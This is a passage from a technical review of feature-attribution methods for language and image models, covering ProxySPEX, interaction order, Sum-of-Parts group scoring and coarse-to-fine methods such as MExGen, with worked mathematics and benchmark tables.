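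Still, any model that recognises phrases should show this kind of hierarchy. If a model responds to three words only when all three are present, its response is an AND function. Written in parity form, that function has equally large terms for the triple and all of its subsets.

ProxySPEX makes use of the hierarchy in four steps:

1. Draw random masks, keeping each feature with probability 1/2, and run the language model on them.
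2. Train boosted decision trees to predict the output from the mask. Trees suit hierarchical functions because they add features one split at a time, and a split on the first feature of an interaction is easier to find if that feature also has an effect of its own.
3. Compute the trees' parity coefficients exactly and keep the largest ones. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.
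4. Estimate the remaining coefficients again by regression on the original outputs, if cross-validation shows that this helps.

The third step works from the leaves upwards. At each split, it averages the coefficients of the two branches, and half of their difference becomes the coefficient of the same set with the splitting feature added. Suppose a tree reproduces the outputs for "never fails" by splitting first on "never" and then on "fails". With "never" masked, the output is 0 without "fails" and −1 with it, so the constant and the coefficient for "fails" are both −0.5. With "never" kept, the output is −1 without "fails" and +1 with it, so the constant is 0 and the coefficient is 1. Averaging the branches gives −0.25 for the constant and 0.25 for "fails". Halving the differences gives 0.25 for "never" and 0.75 for the pair. The direct calculation gives the same values.

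Butler and colleagues gave each method $\alpha\, d \log_2 d$ evaluations, where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is 2, 4, 6 or 8. For 100 features, this is about 1,300 to 5,300 evaluations, compared with 31,488 for SPEX at its standard setting. The tests covered Sentiment and DROP texts of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 features, which were tested with CLIP. The main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters for DROP and HotpotQA, but the appendix lists a 3-billion-parameter model.

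ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 percent more faithful than the lasso on average. With more evaluations, ProxySPEX kept improving while the lasso levelled off, because extra evaluations cannot reduce the lasso's additive error. Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of the comparison, citing the earlier finding that its $R^2$ was below 0. SPEX caught up with the lasso only at larger numbers of evaluations, so the lasso is the better choice of the two when fewer are available.

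Another test compared the methods on nearly complete inputs. Each method chose a small number of features to remove, aiming to change the output as much as possible. Removing the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those the lasso chose. This is useful evidence because the methods had learned from half-masked inputs. However, the test required them only to find influential features, and a method can do that well without accurately predicting the size of their effect.

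Butler and colleagues found a similar result when they treated 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B as the features and accuracy on history questions as the output. When they switched off most of the heads, the model answered new questions more accurately with the heads ProxySPEX selected than with those the lasso selected. This held for early, middle and late layers.

ProxySPEX is less reliable when large interactions occur without smaller ones among the same features. The researchers built an artificial function from ten random parity terms of five features each, with no smaller terms, and the trees had trouble learning it. No single feature in this function has an effect on average, so a tree's first split doesn't improve its predictions.

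### Why would interactions be few and small?

SPEX assumes that few coefficients are large and that they belong to small sets of features, so it reports a short list of small sets partly because of its design. It searches only for sets of up to five features, and with 256 bins in each of its three groups it can recover at most several hundred coefficients. Its output is therefore not evidence that the model lacks larger or more numerous interactions.

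For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX kept 82 coefficients on average, far fewer than one per word, and these predicted 71 percent of the variation on masks it had not seen. SPEX assumes sparsity, but it could not have predicted this well if there were none. The other 29 percent could come from large sets of features, thousands of small interactions or errors in the estimated coefficients.

For short inputs, the same experiments provide evidence that does not depend on sparsity. Kang and colleagues also fitted Faith-Banzhaf scores, which include every set up to a chosen order. Because parity terms are uncorrelated under equally weighted masks, each rise in $R^2$ estimates the share of variation at the newly added order. These are the shares for inputs of 8 to 15 features:

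| Order | Sentiment (words) | HotpotQA (sentences) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single features | 84% | 38% |
| Pairs | 12% | 25% |
| Triples | 3% | 14% |
| Sets of four | 1% | 7% |
| Larger sets and estimation error | about 0% | 16% |

Interactions in the sentiment model were almost entirely of low order. The question-answering model fit that description only roughly, since pairs and triples mattered about as much as single sentences and the shares declined slowly as order increased. This makes sense because answering a HotpotQA question requires facts from several sentences.

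Theory offers some reasons to expect low order. Butler and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin, who showed why transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have trouble learning functions that are sensitive to many parts of the input at once, with parity of all features as the extreme case. They also cite Abbe and colleagues, who studied how networks learn a complicated term more easily when simpler terms lead up to it, as in $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. This could explain both the low orders and the hierarchy. Kang and colleagues also cite Yang and Salman's analysis, but it concerns networks before training.

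A standard identity connects sensitivity to order and suggests a direct test. If each order counts in proportion to its share of the variation, the average order is

$$\frac{\sum_T |T|\, p(T)^2}{\operatorname{Var} f} = \frac{1}{4 \operatorname{Var} f} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \setminus \{i\})\big)^2\Big]$$

where $S$ is a random mask that keeps each feature with probability 1/2. The right-hand side needs no list of interactions. One can draw a random mask, run the model with and without one randomly chosen feature, and repeat. For "never fails" the average order is 1.8. For a 500-word text to have an average order of 3, adding or removing one word from a random mask must typically change the output by only about 15 percent of its standard deviation. A model that is robust to small changes in already damaged text therefore has to have mostly low-order interactions.

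Low-order interactions can still be numerous, since 500 words form 124,750 pairs. The average order could be close to 2 whether ten of those pairs interact or all of them do. The number of other features each feature interacts with matters more for the additive fit, because $R^2$ need not fall with length if that number stays fixed. This could explain the slow decline on long Sentiment reviews, but so could DistilBERT's limit on input length.

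### Do the results carry over to larger models?

The $R^2$ measurements come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. ContextCite's rankings and AttriBoT's paragraph sums cover models with up to 70 billion parameters, but neither measures how much variation an additive fit explains. A larger model could be more additive, for example because it finds the relevant sentence more reliably, or less additive because it combines more facts.

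Scores computed on one language model may not carry over to another. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) computed leave-one-out scores for yes/no reading questions on eleven models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. For a typical pair of models, one model's scores explained 45 percent of the variation in the other's for sentences and 17 percent for single words. The two 70-billion-parameter Llamas agreed best, at 83 percent for sentences. Repeated measurements agreed at over 91 percent, so random noise was not the main cause of the differences between models. The study did not test whether the scores add up, but it shows that two models can often give the same answer while relying on different parts of the text.

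The question matters in practice because some providers hide the probabilities that these methods need. Chlenski and colleagues had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families for that reason. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) instead runs a small open model on altered prompts and measures how probable the closed model's answer remains. It then fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. The resulting scores describe how the small model responds to the prompt, so they explain the closed model only if the two respond alike.

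The sentence scores of one language model sometimes match those of another. In the AttriBoT experiments, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter version when both scored the larger model's answer. Chlenski and colleagues found that agreement between models depends heavily on the prompt. Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82 percent of the time in the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, and 47 percent of the time in the other two thirds.

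## Does scoring groups of features remove the error?

Scoring whole sentences instead of words makes a long prompt manageable and also captures some interactions between words. Scored as one phrase, "never fails" gets +1, exactly how much the two words together raise the output. You et al. proved that well-chosen groups can remove additive error completely. But for some functions, the groups have to be so large or so numerous that the explanation is of little use. The model they built to find groups also departs from the theorem in several ways.

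### The zero-error theorem

The theorem is about polynomials. Collect all the terms that multiply exactly the same features, whatever the powers, and let $G_i$ be the set of features in the $i$-th collection. A polynomial with $m$ such groups is

$$f(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i(x_{G_i})$$

Give each group the score $\phi_i = q_i(x_{G_i})$, and remove features by setting them to zero. Every product in $q_i$ contains every feature of $G_i$, so $q_i$ vanishes as soon as one of them is removed. For every set $S$, it follows that

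$$f(S) - f(\varnothing) = \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \phi_i, \qquad f(D) - f(D \setminus S) = \sum_{G_i \cap S \neq \varnothing} \phi_i$$

When a user adds features to an empty input, a group counts only after all its features have been added. When a user removes features from the full input, a group counts as lost as soon as any of its features is removed. Under these rules, at most $m$ scores are needed for zero insertion and deletion error.

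Single-feature scores have a large total deletion error on the product of $d$ features. Group scoring uses one group for this function, the whole input, with a score of 1. The predicted change is 1 when all the features are added, which completes the group, and 0 when fewer are added. Removing any feature breaks the group, so the predicted loss is 1. All of these predictions are correct. The two overlapping products need two groups, blocks 1 and 2 and blocks 2 and 3, each with a score of 1. Removing one feature of block 2 breaks both groups, so the predicted fall is from 2 to 0, which is also correct.

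For the product, the explanation is in effect that all twenty features matter together. This is more informative than twenty scores of 0.05, because it shows that deleting any one feature destroys the output. The same explanation would be almost uninformative for a photograph or a contract.

### How many groups a function needs

The insertion equation is the AND form of $f$, so the group scores are AND coefficients. No other scores satisfy the equation for every $S$. A function therefore needs exactly one group for each non-zero AND coefficient other than the constant.

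| Function of 10 features | Groups needed for zero error |
| --- | --- |
| AND | 1 |
| Sum of single-feature effects | 10 |
| Sum of AND terms for all pairs | 45 |
| At least 6 features present | 386 |
| OR | 1,023 |
| Parity | 1,023 |

A set of $d$ features can require up to $2^d - 1$ group scores, one for each non-empty subset. The two-word phrase "never fails" requires all three, with −1 for "never", −1 for "fails" and +3 for the pair.

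OR is a simple function, but it needs the maximum number of groups because a group counts only when all its members are present. If a group counted as soon as one member was present, a single group would represent OR exactly, and AND would need 1,023. The theorem's groups are therefore a poor fit for repetitive documents, which behave like OR.

### The Sum-of-Parts model

The theorem does not show how to find the groups. You and colleagues train a model to do it. Their Sum-of-Parts framework (SOP) starts from an existing model, the backbone, and has three components:

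1. A *group generator* uses a copy of most of the backbone to represent each feature, then applies attention to score the features for each group. Each group keeps the 20 percent of features with the highest attention.
2. The *frozen backbone* makes a prediction $y_i$ from each group, with all other features set to zero.
3. A *group selector* gives each group a weight $c_i$. It uses sparsemax, a function whose weights add up to 1 and can be exactly zero, so only some of the groups count.

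The output is $\sum_i c_i y_i$, with at most 20 groups. Training needs only the task's usual labels, so nobody has to mark which features belong together. The hard 20 percent cut-off blocks the gradient, so during training SOP scales each group's prediction by the attention on the kept features minus the attention on the rest.

SOP can't represent the function that motivated it, since the product of all features needs a group that contains every feature. SOP also averages complete predictions, whereas a group's score in the theorem is what the group adds beyond the smaller groups inside it. Suppose two groups each contain a dog's face, lead the backbone to a logit of 10 for "beagle", and have a weight of 0.5. Under the theorem's deletion rule, removing a patch they share would lower the logit by the full 10. But the backbone would probably still recognise the dog from the other patches, and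 SOP would choose new groups and weights for the edited picture.

SOP's contributions add up to its output on the original input. You et al. count this as perfect fidelity, but it is the same property as the local accuracy of Shapley values, and it does not cover altered inputs.

### What the benchmark compared

You et al. tested SOP on photographs (ImageNet-S, with a vision transformer as the backbone), simulated maps of the universe (CosmoGrid, with a convolutional network) and reading comprehension (MultiRC, with the language model BERT).

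| Method | ImageNet-S, error rate | CosmoGrid, squared error | MultiRC, error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backbone on the full input | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.318 |
| SOP | 0.267 | 0.025 | 0.366 |
| SHAP-based version | 0.306 | 0.028 | 0.455 |
| LIME-based version | 0.327 | 0.049 | 0.475 |

SOP had the lowest error of all the explainable models on the first two tasks and tied for the lowest on the third. Its error on photographs was still nearly three times the backbone's.

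This test compares how well a classifier does on one fifth of a picture with an average over several such fifths that SOP learned to choose. The SHAP- and LIME-based versions compute a score for each feature, keep the top 20 percent as one group, and run the backbone on that group alone. They never add up the scores to predict anything, so the test does not measure additive error.

The SHAP and LIME scores were probably also poor estimates. You et al. allowed these methods 20 model evaluations per input, the same number as SOP. The vision transformer divides a picture into 196 patches, and 20 outputs cannot determine 196 separate scores.

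The number of groups seems to matter more than how well SOP chooses them. Performance on ImageNet-S levelled off at five groups, and using two instead raised the error rate by 6 percentage points. That would put the error at about 0.33, no better than with the single group chosen by SHAP.

You and colleagues also report insertion and deletion scores, which are not the errors in the theorem. To compute these scores, they grow or shrink all groups in steps of 10 percent of the features and track the predicted probability relative to its value on the full input. On ImageNet-S, SOP had the best insertion score (0.930, higher is better) and the best deletion score (0.109, lower is better), compared with 0.878 and 0.421 for the SHAP-based version. On MultiRC, SOP had the best insertion score but the worst deletion score. You and colleagues object that the deletion test favours models that rely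 on few features, since a model with several sources of evidence can lose one and still predict well. The objection is reasonable, but it also means that a good deletion score is weak evidence of a faithful explanation.

A further check tested whether the shape of a group already identifies the class, in which case the group's weight would explain little. A convolutional network given only the masks from SOP predicted the class correctly 0.10 percent of the time, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. It was correct 13.4 percent of the time with masks from one gradient-based method. However, a linear classifier reached 2.6 percent on SOP's masks, so they do contain some information about the class.

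### Voids, clusters and what is inside a group

The cosmology experiment shows how researchers might use group scores. The network takes maps of how matter is distributed across the sky and predicts $\Omega_m$, the average density of matter in the universe, and $\sigma_8$, how unevenly that matter is spread. Cosmologists wanted to know which structures in the maps these predictions depend on.

You et al. sorted SOP's groups into voids (large regions of low density) and clusters (small, very dense regions). Voids had an average weight of 50.7 percent in predictions of $\Omega_m$ and 41.5 percent in predictions of $\sigma_8$, compared with 34.0 and 28.5 percent for clusters. Many voids had a weight of 100 percent. An earlier study of such networks also found that voids were the most important structures in maps with little noise.

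The labels are loose, though. A group counted as a cluster if more than 1.5 percent of its pixels were very dense, so over 98 percent of it could be something else, and a group's weight does not show which of its pixels mattered. You et al. also ask whether the importance of voids is surprising, given that voids cover much more of the sky. The weights describe SOP rather than the original network, and SOP's squared error was almost three times that of the original.

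The same gap exists for photographs. One group holds about 39 patches, which the backbone can combine in any way. There are about 550 billion ways to mask those patches, and a single group score summarises all of them. If a user wants to know which part of the group matters, the problem of additive error arises again within the group.

People did not clearly benefit from the groups either. In a test on 100 images, online workers saw explanations for four classes and guessed which class the model had predicted. Their accuracy was similar with most methods, and the error bars were too wide to show which method was best.

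### A later test of the learned groups

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, trained SOP on 11 image datasets to compare it with their own method. They asked whether the evidence credited to a region comes from that region. In a vision transformer, each patch takes in information from all the others, so a score for a bird's beak may reflect the rest of the bird. They tested this by running the model on each region with all patches outside it removed.

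SOP did well on this test because it already processes its groups separately. On photographs of 200 bird species, its accuracy fell from 80.5 to 75.5 percent. The accuracy of ProtoViT, which compares image regions with learned examples, fell from 82.5 to 0.7 percent.

On the bird photographs, SOP's 20 groups overlapped almost completely, so SOP had in effect selected the same region 20 times. On average, the area shared by two groups was 97 percent of the area they covered together, and all 20 groups together covered 21 percent of the picture. You and colleagues had noticed that groups from the same attention unit tend to be similar, and they used only one unit for photographs.

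Tomczyk and colleagues also compared each group's claimed contribution with the effect of removing that group, and found a rank correlation of 0.04. This is weak evidence against the scores, because the groups were nearly identical and their effects differed too little to rank meaningfully.

With a larger backbone, they separated the cost of grouping from the cost of using a frozen model:

| Model | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
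| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain classifier, no explanation | 92.1% | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| SOP | 91.3% | 74.9% | 66.4% |
| SOP, last layers retrained on separate groups | 91.9% | 87.4% | 91.6% |

Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, so much of SOP's error seems to come from running a model on partial images it wasn't trained on, rather than from the groups.

Their own model, IsoPartFormer, divides the object into about five non-overlapping parts. Its output is the exact sum of one term for each part and one for each pair of parts. Its accuracy on birds was 91.9 percent. To report one number per part, it splits each pair's term equally between the two parts, as the Shapley value does. These numbers had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing a part. This correlation depends on keeping the parts fixed. When the researchers let the model find the object and its parts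 again after each edit, the correlation dropped from 0.93 to 0.62.

### Sentences, segments and other fixed groups

Most users skip the learning step and take groups that already exist, such as sentences, paragraphs or segments of an image. If the groups do not overlap, it is possible to work out exactly what happens to the interactions. Let $A(U)$ be the AND coefficient of a set $U$ of groups when users can only keep or remove whole groups. Then

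$$A(U) = \sum_{T \text{ has members in exactly the groups of } U} a(T)$$

A group's score is the sum of all the coefficients inside it. The phrase "never fails" scores +1, which doesn't show that either word alone would lower the output. An additive fit over groups can be perfect even when every group contains many interactions.

*GRANITE* (2026) splits a dataset into regions where different explanations agree. When it scores groups of features, it likewise reduces interactions between groups but not those within them. *GRANITE* recommends scoring groups for features that people interpret together anyway, such as related genes or the readings of one sensor.

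Grouping never raises the order of an interaction, because three features belong to at most three groups. But it can make the additive fit worse. Take the function

$$f = 2.5\,z_1 - 2.5\,z_2 + z_1 z_3$$

with $z_i = \pm 1$ for kept and removed features, as before. Single-feature scores explain 93 percent of the variation. If features 1 and 2 form a group, they are always kept or removed together, so their separate effects cancel. What remains is a pure interaction between the group and feature 3, and the additive $R^2$ falls to zero.

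Additive scores can be accurate for groups designed for the purpose. *AtomEx* (2026) explains an image classifier with at most ten groups, few enough to test every combination. An additive model accounted for 99.97 percent of the variation in the logit. That result does not carry over to image segments in general, because *AtomEx* builds its classifier around its groups, and because the largest group supplied on average half of the total absolute contribution, which makes an additive fit easier. A second version of the classifier, additive by construction, was equally faithful but gave worse explanations because it needed larger areas of the image to reach the same output.

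One could instead choose groups so that interacting features always end up together. Xu and colleagues search for such a partition and prove that the best one never puts two features together if their effects add up. This considerably narrows the search, which would otherwise cover 115,975 partitions for 10 features and about 52 trillion for 20. If no interaction may cross a boundary, groups that share a feature have to merge, as in the additive models of Refaeli and colleagues. The two overlapping products then become a single group containing the whole input.

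Scoring groups helps with repeated information. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) measures how much information a piece of text adds about the output when the rest of the context is already known. Two sentences that state the same fact can each add nothing, even though the pair adds a lot. Adding text to a group never lowers its score on this measure, so a group always scores at least as high as any of its members, but long passages also have an advantage over short ones.

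The best group size also depends on the attribution method. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the sources of an AI agent's actions through a conversation, compared scoring sentences with scoring words on 20 conversations. Sentences were clearly better with scores from averaged attention weights, but a second attention-based method had mixed results on one of the two datasets.

### From paragraphs to words

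Coarse-to-fine methods, such as Focus-LIME, split only the important groups. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier one, MExGen, which divides a text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. In the paper's summarisation tests, MExGen scored all the sentences first, then split a few into phrases and scored the phrases together with the unsplit sentences.

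Scoring groups first takes far fewer model evaluations. Suppose a document has 100 sentences of 20 words, and each unit takes ten evaluations to score. Scoring all 2,000 words takes 20,000 evaluations. Scoring the sentences and then splitting the top three into words takes 2,570, with 1,000 in the first round and 1,570 in the second, which scores 60 words and the 97 remaining sentences.

MExGen limits which units it masks together to keep computation proportional to the number of units. Its version of SHAP masks only units close to the one it is scoring, and its version of LIME masks only a few at a time. The SHAP version can therefore miss an interaction between the first and last paragraphs of a contract.

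Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring text, up to 20 percent of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. The table shows the average change as an area under a curve, where higher is better. PartitionSHAP is the default method for text in the *shap* library.

| Task and model | MExGen, LIME version | MExGen, SHAP version | MExGen, leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
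| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

The advantage was large for the small DistilBart model and slight for the others. On Flan-UL2, the leave-one-out variant of MExGen did worse than PartitionSHAP even though it split the text at the same levels as the other variants, so splitting the text sensibly was not enough alone to beat PartitionSHAP.

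*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. It first scores the components of an agent's history, then the sentences inside the influential ones. One of its two sentence scores measures how probable the agent's action is when only that sentence is left, which is a form of insertion. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses MExGen to find the highest-scoring sentence in a passage, then scores the words within it.

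A mistake in the first round is hard to correct later. *CafGa* (2025), a tool that lets users define their own groups of words, points out that splitting only the highest-scoring group can miss important words elsewhere. Interactions and cancellation make this more likely. For example, two paragraphs that repeat the same decisive fact both get low leave-one-out scores, so the search never splits them. A sentence with one strongly positive and one strongly negative word can also score zero. Splitting every group whose members might cancel would avoid these errors but lose most of the reduction in computation.

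Users may not prefer finer scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners and found no significant preference between explanations that divided the text only into sentences and those that divided it further into phrases.
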